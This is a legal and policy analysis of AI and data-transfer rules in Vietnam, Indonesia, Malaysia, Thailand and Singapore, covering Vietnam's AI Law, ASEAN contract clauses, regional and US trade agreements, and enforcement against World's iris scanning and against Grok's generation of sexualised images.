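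She may have more success claiming compensation. Under Article 29, a deployer must pay for damage caused by a high-risk system even if everyone followed the rules, unless the victim intentionally caused all the damage or the damage arose from force majeure or an emergency. Tilleke & Gibbins describe this as strict liability that applies even to a fully compliant provider, but Article 29 names the deployer. The university would pay first and could recover the money from the company only if the two had agreed to this. Thailand's draft would make those responsible jointly liable, which is fairer to a deployer that could not have found the defect. A Vietnamese university should negotiate a right to reimbursement before it buys the software.

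### When the deployer is the state

Article 27 gives public bodies extra duties. Their officials are responsible for reviewing what an AI system produces, and the system does not replace their authority to decide. An agency that runs a high-risk system, or one with a significant effect on human rights or social justice, must prepare an impact assessment and publish it, except for secrets and personal data.

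The agency must also follow the national AI ethics framework, which the science minister issued in a circular, as Viet Nam News reported in March 2026 (*AI use must ensure safety, not cause harm to human life*). The law only encourages companies to apply the framework.

These duties would have been useful in Indonesia, where the government plans to let AI select households for cash transfers without a comparable statutory requirement of human review. But the Vietnamese list is hard to reconcile with them. One entry covers a system that stops payments under the state's policies for ethnic minorities when it detects suspected fraud, with no independent check beforehand. The list requires certification for this system, although Article 27 seems to make it unlawful because no official reviews the result before it takes effect. The government could reply that an official can review it afterwards,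 but by then the family has already lost payments. Article 27 should prevail because it ranks above the prime minister's decision.

Another entry covers AI that sorts people by ethnicity or religion so that officials can apply administrative measures to them. Certification could show that the system has technical files and a way for people to intervene, but not that officials should be sorting people this way.

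### Personal data in the logs

A log detailed enough to explain a wrong mark will probably contain the essay, the student's identity, the mark and any correction by the lecturer. The company can probably keep this log without the student's separate consent, because Vietnam's data protection law allows processing without consent when another law provides for it. This exception covers what inspection requires but not training AI on the student's essay, and Article 7 of the AI Law separately prohibits developing AI with data used in breach of data protection law.

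The provider, which in this case is in Singapore, must keep operating logs. If the university sends the logs there, it makes a cross-border transfer and must file a transfer impact assessment with the Ministry of Public Security, even if the software runs in Hanoi.

Under Article 14, the company needs logs only at the level necessary for assessment and inspection, so a better arrangement is possible in which the university keeps the full record in Hanoi and sends the company error statistics and software versions. The contract would have to guarantee that inspectors could still obtain the full record. Letting the company's engineers read the full record from Singapore could make the transfer rules apply again.

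Decree 142 lets a provider whose system uses personal data use its data protection impact assessment in place of the AI classification dossier, or combine the two, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. This works well for a bank that builds its own credit model, since the bank is both the AI provider and the data controller. It works less well for the essay software, because the university assesses its own students' data while the company has to classify a product it may sell to twenty universities. A start-up that uses its exemption from the data protection assessment has no assessment to reuse.

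The shared document does not replace the conformity assessment or the transfer file. It also does not specify what happens to the AI classification if the Ministry of Public Security rejects the data protection assessment that the classification relies on.

### Foreign providers and the 2027 deadlines

The law applies to foreign organisations involved in AI activities in Vietnam. A foreign provider that supplies a high-risk system in Vietnam needs a legal contact point there. If the system requires outside certification, the provider needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative. The six systems that require this certification are surgical robots and tools for public bodies and courts, so few foreign AI companies will need an office because of this law, though the cybersecurity law may still require one.

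The October 2025 draft of the law, VIBonline's *DU THAO LUAT TRI TUE NHAN TAO* (2025), had a broader scope. It covered foreign activity that affected Vietnam's market or users wherever it took place, wording that the final law lacks. An American company that sells a chatbot to Vietnamese customers probably still provides AI in Vietnam, but one whose model reaches them through another company's product has a stronger argument that it does not. In June, Tilleke & Gibbins considered the local presence rule unclear for cross-border services. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning local operations requirement in Decree No. 2026/ND-CP* records a local operations requirement in the February draft of the decree, which the government apparently rejected.

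Listed systems operating before 15 August 2026 must comply before 1 September 2027 if they are in healthcare, education or finance, and before 1 March 2027 otherwise. Systems that start within six months after 15 August must comply before 1 March 2027 in every sector. A university that began marking essays with software on 10 August has more than a year to comply, while one that began at the end of that month has six months. The government published the list six weeks before it took effect, so providers in these three sectors had a reason to launch early.

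The same two dates apply to systems outside the list only if they were operating before 1 March 2026. A medium-risk chatbot launched in April had to comply at once, although its provider could not yet notify the ministry through the portal, which opened on 28 August, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026). During the grace periods, the authorities can still suspend a system that could cause serious damage.

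### Penalties

Article 29 provides for administrative penalties and, in serious cases, criminal liability, but it leaves the government to set the administrative penalties. By early December 2026, the government did not seem to have issued a decree setting fines for breaches of the AI Law. Decree 142 has no schedule of fines, as *Decree 142/2026/NĐ-CP AI Law Compliance*, by the compliance software company AesirX, points out.

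Two decrees from November set penalties in related areas. Decree 401 sets fines of up to 200 million dong (about $7,700) for organisations that break the rules of the digital technology industry, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) reports that it applies from 22 December. But the AI Law repealed the AI chapter of the digital technology industry law, so the decree may not cover the new duties on logs and human control. Decree 415 penalises breaches of the rules for regulatory sandboxes in science and technology, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Quy định về xử phạt vi phạm quy định trong cơ chế* (2026). It could apply to a company that breaks the terms of an AI trial.

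Under the AI Law, a provider that keeps no logs can therefore face suspension but apparently not a fine. If it keeps logs and unlawfully sends them abroad, the data protection law allows a fine of up to 5% of revenue. For now, companies have a stronger financial incentive to follow the transfer rules than to keep logs.

### How much came from Brussels

Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* finds that Vietnam's law was considerably influenced by the EU's AI Act of 2024 and takes many concepts from it. This would make the law an example of the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules abroad. The rules can spread when companies follow them everywhere because running one product is cheaper than running two, or when governments copy them.

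Vietnam's law plainly copies the structure of the EU's AI Act. Both laws divide duties between providers and deployers, sort systems by risk, require conformity assessments of high-risk systems and let most providers do these assessments themselves. Both require machine-readable marks on AI-generated images and sound. Their definitions of an AI system are also nearly the same, but this is weaker evidence of copying because the EU took much of its wording from the OECD.

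| Matter | EU AI Act | Vietnam's AI Law |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and credit scoring | Generally high-risk | Hiring not listed; lending listed only without human approval and above a threshold |
| Operating logs | Kept for at least six months | Kept at the level inspection needs; no set period |
| General-purpose models | Separate duties for their providers | Classification only as part of a system |
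| Explanation | A right to one for certain individual decisions | Public information about how the system works |
| Maximum fine | 7% of worldwide turnover, for prohibited practices | None apparently set by early December 2026 |

Vietnam's AI law moved away from the EU's approach during drafting. VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings* describes a draft with a tier of banned systems and fines of up to 2% of revenue. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law* describes such revenue-linked fines as a sign of the EU's influence. *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms* (Dinh, 2025) reports that by November 2025 the government had removed data localisation and registration requirements for foreign providers and cut the duties for general-purpose models. The final law also dropped the banned tier and the 2% fines, but it kept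 some of the bans as prohibited acts, including harmful deception with deepfakes and the exploitation of children or disabled people.

This history counts against a strong version of the Brussels effect. If access to the European market had required Vietnam to match EU rules, it could hardly have removed so many of them within weeks. The government seems to have used the EU Act as a convenient template and kept the rules that suited its aim of attracting AI companies.

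Other parts of the law draw little from the EU's AI Act. Ten of the law's 35 articles deal with infrastructure, subsidies, training and other support for the industry. Article 16 requires important AI applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure, once the prime minister has listed them. The compensation rule for deployers has no equivalent in the EU Act. The entry on sorting people by ethnicity or religion differs even more from the Act, which bans, with narrow exceptions, AI that infers a person's race or religion from biometric data.

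The effect may be stronger on companies than on the statute. Decree 142 accepts equivalent international technical documentation, so a provider that has prepared documentation for the EU can probably reuse much of it in Vietnam. But a recruiter whose software is high-risk under the EU Act can use it in Vietnam without a conformity assessment, and the AI Law does not require the recruiter to keep operating logs.

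## ASEAN instruments and US trade agreements on data transfers

A company that sends customers' messages from all five countries to one AI model cannot cover every transfer with a single instrument. The closest option is a set of model contract clauses from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the region's 11-member intergovernmental body. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand accept these clauses as a safeguard for transfers. In Vietnam, a company can include them in its transfer file but must still submit the file. Indonesia's law could allow such contracts, but the agency that would assess them does not exist yet.

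*Maximising the benefits of cross-border data flow regulation*, part of the OECD's review of digital trade in the region, sorts national rules by how much they leave to companies. In Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, a company can generally transfer data once it has a recognised safeguard. The OECD places Indonesia and Vietnam among the countries that tend to require official approval case by case, which overstates how strict they are. The OECD notes that Indonesia's 2022 law relies on safeguards instead of formal reporting, and its account of Vietnam mostly describes an older decree. Vietnam now lets a company start the transfer and file afterwards. Even so, signing a standard contract does less to meet the transfer rules in these two countries than in the other three.

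### The ASEAN clauses

ASEAN's senior digital officials endorsed the model contractual clauses for data transfers in January 2021. ASEAN (2021) presents them as a voluntary baseline, drawn from a non-binding 2016 regional data protection framework. Companies may add terms that do not contradict the clauses, or use another mechanism such as consent or binding corporate rules.

The ASEAN Model Contractual Clauses have two modules. A controller signs Module 1 with a processor, as when a Singapore shop gives a Malaysian courier its customers' addresses. Module 2 is for a recipient that will use the data for its own purposes, such as a Cambodian clothing retailer that buys a shoemaker's marketing database.

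The choice of module affects whether a company that hosts an AI model may train on its client's data. Under Module 1, the host may process the data only on the client's instructions and for the purposes listed in an appendix, so it may not train its next model on them unless the client agrees. In Module 2, the clause that limits the recipient to stated purposes is optional. A company that omits it has little contractual ground to object if the host trains on messages from the company's customers, although the host would still need a lawful basis.

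Neither module mentions AI. When a Module 1 contract ends, the host must return the personal data or stop keeping it. This requirement covers logs containing customers' messages but perhaps not a model trained on those messages. A company that wants the contract to cover the model would have to add the term on model weights that Thailand's draft AI guidelines recommend.

ASEAN and the European Commission have also published a joint guide that compares these clauses with the EU's standard contractual clauses. It shows a company that uses one set what it would need to add to comply with the other, but it does not make the two interchangeable. If a Bangkok company receives data from a German firm under the EU clauses, it must generally preserve their protection when it passes the data on. The EU clauses require the parties to assess whether the destination's law would prevent the recipient from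 honouring the contract, while the ASEAN clauses only encourage exporters to carry out due diligence on the recipient.

In January 2025, ASEAN's digital ministers adopted a similar guide to the clauses of a network of Ibero-American data protection authorities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN*.

### From Bangkok to Singapore and the United States

Suppose a Bangkok hotel chain uses a model hosted in Singapore to draft replies to guests' complaints. When the Singapore host's servers are busy, it passes some complaints to an American company's data centre in Oregon.

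The hotel needs a lawful basis under Thai law for using the complaints in this way, and the clauses do not supply one. Under the clauses, the hotel promises the host that it has collected and is transferring the data lawfully. If a guest mentions a shellfish allergy, the hotel may need her explicit consent whether or not it has signed a contract with the host.

The ASEAN clauses help the hotel meet Thailand's transfer test for sending the complaints to Singapore. According to the OECD, Thai rules name them among the contracts that exporters can use when the regulator has not found the destination's data protection adequate. The hotel signs Module 1 with the host, listing its guests as the people whose data is transferred and drafting replies as the purpose. It does not have to file the contract with the regulator. The host must then secure the data, tell the hotel about breaches and pass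 on any requests from guests.

Thai law also requires that people can enforce their rights. ASEAN puts the relevant terms in an addendum, and PDPC's *Guidance for Use of ASEAN Model Contractual Clauses in Singapore* (2021) states that Singapore's Act does not require it. A Singapore host's standard contract may therefore omit the addendum, and the hotel should insist on including it. Even with the addendum, a guest could directly enforce only the host's duty to refer her requests to the hotel. She could not enforce the ban on using her complaint for other purposes, though she might get compensation for a breach if national law allows it.

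The transfer to Oregon is harder because the host must notify the hotel in writing, give it a reasonable opportunity to object, and bind the American company to the same duties. The clauses do not cover what happens if the hotel objects. A hotel that wants a veto can write one into the contract, or require the host to keep all its complaints in Singapore.

The hotel remains responsible for this transfer under Thai law. If the host also trained its own model on the complaints, it would have to satisfy Singapore's transfer rule before sending them to Oregon. PDPC lets companies adapt the ASEAN clauses for countries outside ASEAN, so the host could use a version of the same contract.

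The adaptation needs care because the clauses define an enforcement authority as one with powers under an ASEAN country's law. If an American court ordered the data centre to hand over a guest's complaint and keep the order secret, the contract would require the data centre to give notice before disclosing the complaint, but the court order would forbid that notice. The commercial terms that ASEAN offers with the clauses let an exporter end the contract if the recipient cannot comply without breaking local law, but by then the court might already have the complaint.

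The hotel itself must therefore still assess the American part of the transfer. Tilleke & Gibbins reported in January 2026 that companies in Thailand should expect closer scrutiny of transfers and stricter requirements for transfer impact assessments. Signing the clauses would not protect the hotel if the regulator found the transfer unlawful, because ASEAN's terms of use leave regulators free to exercise their powers as they see fit.

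If the chain opened a hotel in Da Nang, it could reuse most of the contract. It would also have to submit Vietnam's transfer file, including diagrams of the host's systems that the clauses do not require the host to draw. For a hotel in Jakarta, the contract might count as an adequate and binding safeguard, but the chain would have to rely largely on its own judgement until Indonesia sets up its agency.

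### Certification under the Global CBPR

Unlike a contract between particular companies, certification covers one company's practices and can support its transfers with many partners. Under the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR), an approved body checks a company's handling of personal data against common requirements, which the company must keep to once certified. A companion scheme, Privacy Recognition for Processors, would suit the hotel's model host. Both grew out of schemes that the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) adopted in 2011, and their global versions launched in June 2025.

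Of the five countries, only Singapore takes part, according to the OECD. Tilleke & Gibbins reported in January 2026 that Thailand was still working towards joining. Thai and Malaysian rules allow certification as a safeguard, but a company would have to check that the regulator accepts this certificate.

| Country | ASEAN clauses | Global CBPR | What the company must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Accepted and encouraged | Takes part | Ensure comparable protection at the destination |
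| Malaysia | Accepted in the 2025 guideline | Does not take part; the guideline allows certification | Assess the transfer and keep records |
| Thailand | Accepted as a contractual safeguard | Working towards joining | Make sure that people can enforce their rights |
| Indonesia | Could serve as a binding safeguard | Does not take part | Judge for itself whether the safeguard is adequate |
| Vietnam | Can serve as the contract in the transfer file | Does not take part | File with the ministry within 60 days |

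A certified host would be a safer choice for the hotel than an uncertified one, because someone outside the host company has examined its practices. The hotel would still need a contract, because a general certificate does not set out what the host may do with the complaints. Certification also does not involve testing the model, so a certified host could still supply one that writes apologies to guests for things that never happened.

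### The ASEAN AI guides

The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which the region's digital ministers endorsed in February 2024, gives advice on that kind of failure. It is for organisations that design, develop or deploy conventional AI for non-military uses. Much of it follows Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework.

The guide advises companies to know where their data came from, check its quality, look for bias and comply with data protection law. It also advises them to test a system before using it and monitor it afterwards, because a model that worked on last year's data may do worse on this year's.

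The guide's advice on human involvement depends on the likelihood and severity of harm. A person can approve each decision, supervise the system and step in when necessary, or let it run alone. Under this approach, a hotel might let an AI model answer a question about a missing towel by itself, but a manager should read and answer a guest's allegation that an employee assaulted her. The guide does not, however, give the guest a right to have a manager involved.

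A supplement on generative AI followed in January 2025. It covers risks such as false answers, deepfakes, leaks of confidential information and people mistaking a fluent system for a human. Many of its recommendations are for governments, such as clarifying how data protection law applies to training data, developing common tests that involve outside testers, and setting up ways to report incidents.

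Vietnam has since made incident reporting a legal duty, and Malaysia plans to. ASEAN could not have imposed that duty through the guides, which are recommendations, not treaties. It also has no AI regulator that could inspect or fine a company. A company must follow the guides only if a national law or a contract requires it. The guides are still useful to a company that operates in several countries and wants one internal procedure, particularly for testing, which most of the data statutes barely cover.

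### The Digital Economy Framework Agreement

ASEAN's members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026. *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026) describes it as ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. It enters into force on 13 May 2027, 180 days after the signing, so no company could rely on it in December 2026.

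Negotiations began in September 2023. By October 2025, after 14 rounds, ministers had announced agreement on most of the substance, according to JETRO (2025), Japan's trade promotion agency. Officials settled the remaining points at the end of May 2026. ASEAN's (2026) statement on the conclusion of the talks lists data governance and privacy, cybersecurity, electronic payments and AI among the subjects covered.

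The agreement will probably not produce a single regional transfer rule soon. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) quotes Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, who welcomed the freedom to move faster than "the slowest member". Gan said countries ready to open data flows in particular sectors could do so together, with safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security, and others could join later. For example, Singapore and Malaysia might open data flows for logistics while Vietnam continued to require transfer files.

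Data transfers were also not among the projects Gan expected to come first, which could include digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents.

techUK's *ASEAN concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)*, an industry association's article from before the text was public, expected a ban on "unnecessary" data localisation. Localisation means requiring companies to keep data in the country. The OECD counted 12 such measures in the region in 2023, up from two in 2012, and put ten of them in its strictest category. Indonesia has five of the strictest kind, including rules for banks and insurers. Whether a ban affects these measures depends on who decides what is unnecessary.

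Earlier trade agreements differ in how much they let governments restrict data transfers. All five countries belong to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which also includes China and Japan. RCEP lets a government restrict data flows when it considers this necessary for a legitimate public policy, and other members cannot dispute measures that it takes for its essential security interests. RCEP also excludes its chapter on electronic commerce from dispute settlement. Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam have accepted a stricter rule in the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), under which a restriction must not be a disguised form of discrimination or go further than its objective requires.

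The difference would matter if another government challenged Vietnam's filing requirement for data transfers. Under the CPTPP, that government could argue that requiring a full filing even for guests' complaints about towels goes further than national security requires. Under RCEP, Vietnam could reply that it is entitled to judge this itself. An exception in DEFA as wide as RCEP's would protect the requirement from such a challenge.

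DEFA's rules on data flows may also exclude financial services. The 2019 ASEAN agreement on electronic commerce, which DEFA replaces, excludes them from its rule on data flows. An AI company that serves banks should check whether DEFA covers its clients before expecting easier transfers.

techUK also expected members to recognise one another's data protection regimes. This would help the hotel more than a general promise about data flows. If Thailand recognised Singapore's protection as adequate, the hotel would no longer need the ASEAN clauses to meet the Thai transfer test for Singapore, though it would still need a safeguard for Oregon. Recognition is also difficult, because Thailand would be relying on Singapore's regulator to protect Thai guests. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* notes that some members put easier data flows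 first, while others prefer domestic oversight, localisation or government access to sensitive data. A treaty cannot remove that disagreement unless some governments give up rules they value.

According to the official economic case, the agreement could help the region's digital economy reach US$2 trillion by 2030, about twice the size ASEAN projects on current trends. That forecast looks optimistic. Cepeda cites an estimate by Google, Temasek and Bain that puts the digital economy at US$368 billion in 2026 and above US$1 trillion only by 2035. The estimates may define the digital economy differently, but by the companies' measure, reaching US$2 trillion by 2030 would require more than fivefold growth in four years. Clearer transfer rules can still be useful without that much growth.

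### Indonesia's promise to the United States

Indonesia and the United States signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on 19 February 2026. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Regional Round-Up* (2026) reports that the agreement provides for American tariffs on selected Indonesian exports, such as textiles and footwear, to fall from 32% to 19%. In return, Indonesia made many commitments, including one on personal data.

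Article 3.2 of the agreement's third annex requires Indonesia to provide legal certainty for transfers by recognising that the United States protects personal data adequately under Indonesian law. Once Indonesia does so, an Indonesian company that sends customers' messages to an American AI company would meet the transfer test without assessing American law itself or relying on a contract. It might still sign a contract that forbids training on the messages, but the transfer test would no longer be a reason to do so.

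Indonesia's commitment to recognise American data protection as adequate appears, from Rajah & Tann Asia's description, to cover the whole United States. The European Commission has done the same only for companies that join a special framework and accept its obligations. The United States has no general federal data protection statute, and the strength of its protection varies by state and sector.

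The agreement must be ratified before it takes effect in Indonesia. Under Article 84 of the trade law, the government must submit it to the House of Representatives, which decides whether it needs parliamentary approval and whether ratification is by statute or presidential regulation. In the spring of 2026, Rajah & Tann Asia still described the agreement as subject to ratification, and Indonesia had not issued a list of adequate countries. A company should use a contract for data transfers until it can confirm that the agreement has been ratified and the list issued.

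The form of ratification could matter as much as the date. A presidential regulation could not remove the data protection law's requirement of equal or higher protection, but a later statute might if parliament made clear that it intended to do so. Rajah & Tann Asia argues that a trade agreement cannot replace the data protection agency's own assessment of American law.

Even so, the promise could influence the outcome. If the agency concluded that American law would give Indonesians too little protection against surveillance or too few ways to complain, publishing that conclusion would put Indonesia in breach of the agreement, and its exporters might lose their lower tariffs. The agency will report to the President, whose government signed the agreement, so it would need unusual independence to publish a finding against the United States.

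Indonesia's Constitutional Court ruled that adequacy is a matter for the executive, but the government must still apply the statutory test. A finding made without an assessment would be much easier to challenge than one supported by evidence. The agency could try to limit its finding to American companies that accept suitable obligations, though the United States could object that this is less than Indonesia promised.

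After Indonesia and the United States announced the outline of their deal in July 2025, the Indonesian communications minister, Meutya Hafid, responded to critics by saying that Indonesia was not handing over data freely and that transfers would take place under Indonesian data protection law. An Indonesian company would indeed still need a lawful basis, and the law's duties on security and access would still apply. But this does not resolve the critics' main objection. Under the same law, transfers are easier when the destination country's data protection is adequate, and the government has already promised to recognise the United States as adequate.

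### Malaysia's softer commitment

Malaysia signed its own reciprocal trade agreement with the United States on 26 October 2025, with a less specific commitment on data. It agreed to facilitate digital trade, including the transfer of data across "trusted" borders with appropriate protection, but did not promise to recognise American law as adequate. It also agreed to consult the United States before making a digital trade agreement with another country that would jeopardise essential American interests.

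The signed agreement could enter into force only after both governments completed their domestic procedures and notified each other, so a company should confirm its current status before relying on it. Even in force, it would not replace the conditions in section 129 of Malaysia's data protection statute.

The commitment could still restrain the Commissioner. If the Commissioner advised companies that American law was not comparable, or required stricter contracts for American AI companies, the United States could complain that Malaysia was obstructing the transfers it had agreed to allow. Malaysia could answer that the agreement calls for appropriate protection. That defence is stronger than any Indonesia would have, because the Malaysian text does not specify what protection is appropriate.

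Malaysia's government has defended the agreement in similar terms, saying that the country keeps the power to make and apply its own laws. For data transfers, this is more convincing than Indonesia's reply, because the Commissioner can still find American protection insufficient without contradicting an express promise. But the Commissioner is more likely to be cautious, having issued only small penalties so far, and may prefer not to start a trade dispute over the wording of a guideline.

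## Two enforcement cases: World's iris scans and the blocking of Grok

In November 2025, Thailand's data protection regulator ordered a company to delete the iris records of 1.2 million people. Less than two months later, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the AI chatbot Grok because its users were making sexualised images of real people. The iris case depended on whether people had validly consented to provide their data. The authorities treated the Grok case as a matter of prohibited content, even though the people in the images had not consented.

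### What World collects

World, formerly Worldcoin, is a digital identity project that offers people a way to prove online that they are human and not an AI system. It comes from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A person looks into a device called an Orb, which photographs her face and irises, according to the law firm BCLP's *Worldcoin directed by HK data privacy regulator to cease operations*. She then receives a World ID and can claim and sell some of the project's cryptocurrency.

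The system derives an iris code from the images, a string of numbers that represents the pattern of her iris. If she tries to register again under another name, the new code will closely match the old one and the system can refuse her. Without this check, one person could collect a hundred IDs and lend them to bots. But the check works only if data derived from her iris remains available for comparison, even after the company has deleted the images.

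### Indonesia suspends a registration

On 4 May 2025, Indonesia's communications ministry suspended the registration World's services needed to operate in the country. It acted on public reports of suspicious activity and summoned two local companies to explain themselves, according to Infobanknews' *Komdigi suspends Worldcoin license, two companies called for clarification* (2025). The Indonesian National Police's *Indonesia Suspends Worldcoin, World ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025) reports that people had complained about offers of tokens worth around Rp800,000 (roughly $50) for an iris scan.

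Tools for Humanity told the ministry that it had collected eye data from more than 500,000 users in Indonesia since 2021. It registered its business there only in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Regulator presses TFH for details on World biometric data collection in Indonesia*.

The ministry announced its findings on 16 June. A technical audit found that the company and its local partner had not fully aligned their documents, systems and procedures with the data protection law, according to Investortrust's *Sanctions Remain, Indonesia Blocks World App Over Ongoing Privacy Breaches* (2025). The ministry had also received reports that World was targeting vulnerable people, including children, the elderly and those with little digital literacy. Company executives had maintained that World met global privacy standards.

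The ministry kept the suspension in place and ordered the company to stop all scanning and processing of iris data, including data it had already hashed (converted into a string that is hard to reverse). To return, the company must also improve its security and never process children's data. Indonesia's lack of a data protection agency did not delay any of this, because the ministry already controlled the registration.

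The deletion order may not cover all the iris codes. Investortrust describes it as covering iris codes and encrypted identifiers stored on users' devices, and VOI's *Komdigi Still Closes World Access* also mentions only data on devices. Detecting duplicates requires comparing a person's code with other people's, so the system must have access to codes beyond those on that person's phone. The order to stop processing should cover those codes, but it would not erase them.

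### Whether an iris code is personal data

Jakarta Globe's *Sam Altman's Tools for Humanity Rolls Out World ID in Indonesia* (2025), published after an interview with the company's chief legal and privacy officer, described World ID as verifying people "without storing personal data". The argument for this is that an iris code contains no name, so someone who obtained a list of 500,000 codes could not tell which one belonged to a particular teacher in Bandung.

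But the code is meant to recognise the teacher if she returns to an Orb. The system can then pick her out from everyone else who has registered, which makes her identifiable under data protection law. The Indonesian ministry evidently took this view, since its orders covered hashed data and iris codes as well as images.

The company would have a better argument if it split each code into encrypted fragments and gave them to separate organisations, so that no organisation could recognise anyone on its own. Singapore's test is whether there is a serious possibility of re-identification, and splitting the codes this way might be enough to pass it. But the organisations would still need to be able to compare codes together for the duplicate check to work.

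If the code is personal data, the teacher can ask the company to delete it, and could then register again and claim more tokens. The company therefore has a commercial reason to regard the codes as anonymous. Bavaria's data protection authority announced a decision, which the company must follow across Europe, that would let everyone who had given World iris data enforce a claim to deletion (BayLDA, 2024).

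### Thailand orders deletion

Thailand's regulator noted risks in the project on 17 May 2025 and later inspected it on site, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Data Protection Committee ordered suspension and deletion of iris-scan records*. On 24 November it issued two orders under the data protection Act. The orders required the operator to stop collecting iris data and report on its compliance within seven days, and to delete the data of 1.2 million people to prevent an unlawful transfer abroad.

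The Nation's *Thailand orders halt to iris-scan crypto scheme, deletes 1.2m biometric records* (2025) gives the regulator's two main reasons. First, people had not consented freely because they were rewarded with tokens. Second, the company claimed that it scanned irises only to verify that people were human, but its system rejected repeat scans, which suggested that it was also checking who they were.

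The regulator's point about purpose is partly right. Refusing repeat scans is not evidence of a hidden agenda, because the project needs to give each person only one ID. But checking whether someone has already registered requires comparing her with everyone in the system, which goes beyond checking that she is human. A company that tells people only that it checks whether they are human has not properly explained how it uses their iris scans.

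The company replied that it had complied with all Thai regulations and been transparent with the authorities. It warned that the suspension could affect "millions of users" who relied on the technology for protection against fraud and AI-driven threats. It paused the scans but planned to challenge the decision in court, according to Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics*.

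By January 2026, the case had also become a criminal investigation. Thailand's Department of Special Investigation (DSI, 2026) reported irregularities in how the project distributed its cryptocurrency and a possible offence under the Computer Crimes Act. It also linked the companies behind the project to a memorandum that the digital ministry had signed with a foreign fund. The ministry has since given investigators evidence that the parties did not follow the memorandum's terms.

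The department's statement does not mention whether the operator had deleted the scans. Kenya handled deletion better. Its High Court ruled in May 2025 that World had collected biometric data unlawfully, and ordered the company to delete it under the data protection regulator's supervision. The regulator confirmed on 20 January 2026 that the company had deleted the data, according to Nairobi Law Monthly's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans' iris data after High Court ruling* (2026).

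### Consent in exchange for payment

Thailand's Act requires a controller to take the utmost account of whether consent is freely given. As The Nation reports it, the regulator seems to have reasoned that a reward alone makes consent unfree. That goes too far, because researchers pay volunteers to give blood samples, and most people would consider those volunteers free to refuse. Someone who declines World's offer is no worse off, whereas an employee who refuses her employer's fingerprint scanner may lose her job.

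There are better reasons to distrust consent in this case. A person cannot replace her iris as she could a stolen password, so she accepts a permanent risk for a single payment whose value may fall the next day. The offer also appeals most to people who need money quickly. Fifty dollars could decide the matter for a street vendor in Jakarta whose rent is due.

The evidence that people did not understand the arrangement is even stronger. According to DSI, most participants came for the cryptocurrency and misunderstood the required consent or were unaware of it. Thai investigators also found organised groups that paid people to have their irises scanned so that others could collect the tokens. People recruited this way may never have learned what World is. Consent is invalid if people do not understand it, whether or not they are paid, so the regulator could have reached the same result without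 a broad rule about rewards.

Some users opposed the deletion order. Leesa-nguansuk (2025), in *Court action aims to stop World App data deletion*, reported that Opas Cherdpunt was gathering 500 people to petition the Central Administrative Court. Opas runs a company that provides locations for Orbs, so the petition was not spontaneous. Still, some adults may well have understood the bargain and wanted to keep it. Opas described the users' loss in terms of the coin's price, which tends to support the regulator's view of why people had agreed.

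A more workable test would be whether people could get the ID without the reward, whether the payment was large for the people the company approached, and whether they could withdraw later without losing what they had received. This would still allow paid medical research. World could meet part of the test by offering the ID without payment, although far fewer people would probably sign up.

Malaysia and Singapore do not seem to have issued comparable orders. In 2024, MIMOS, a Malaysian state research centre, signed a memorandum with World's backers about using the technology, while Singapore's police investigated people suspected of trading World accounts and tokens. Malaysia requires explicit consent for biometric data but has no express rule on paying people to give it. Singapore limits when organisations can make consent a condition of a service, but this offers little protection when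 the service itself is an iris check.

### Two countries block Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on his social network, X. By early January 2026, users were asking it to undress people in photographs, including children.

The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January demanding technical safeguards and effective moderation. In its replies, X relied mainly on users reporting harmful content. MCMC objected that this did not address the risks built into Grok's design and operation, according to TechNode Global (2026). X can remove an image after a report, but by then Grok has already made it and others may have copied it.

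On 7 January, Alexander Sabar, an official at Indonesia's communications ministry, said an initial review had found that Grok lacked adequate safeguards against pornographic images based on real photos, according to VOI's *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X*. The ministry blocked Grok on 10 January and summoned X to explain itself. Malaysia blocked Grok the next day, and RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, notes that the Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. Singapore's authorities contacted X instead of blocking Grok, Koh (2026) reported in *S’pore in talks with X*.

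Indonesia blocked Grok under Article 9 of a 2020 ministerial regulation on private operators of electronic systems. VOI's *Komdigi Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok* explains that operators must ensure that their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited information. The word "facilitate" makes the rule easier to apply to generative AI, because the ministry does not have to prove that the company intended to make any particular image.

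In Malaysia, MCMC's notices cited section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which makes it an offence to send obscene content over a network. MCMC then directed internet providers to restrict access to Grok, according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026). Section 233 gives no power to block, so the direction probably rested on another provision of the same Act that requires licensed providers to help prevent offences.

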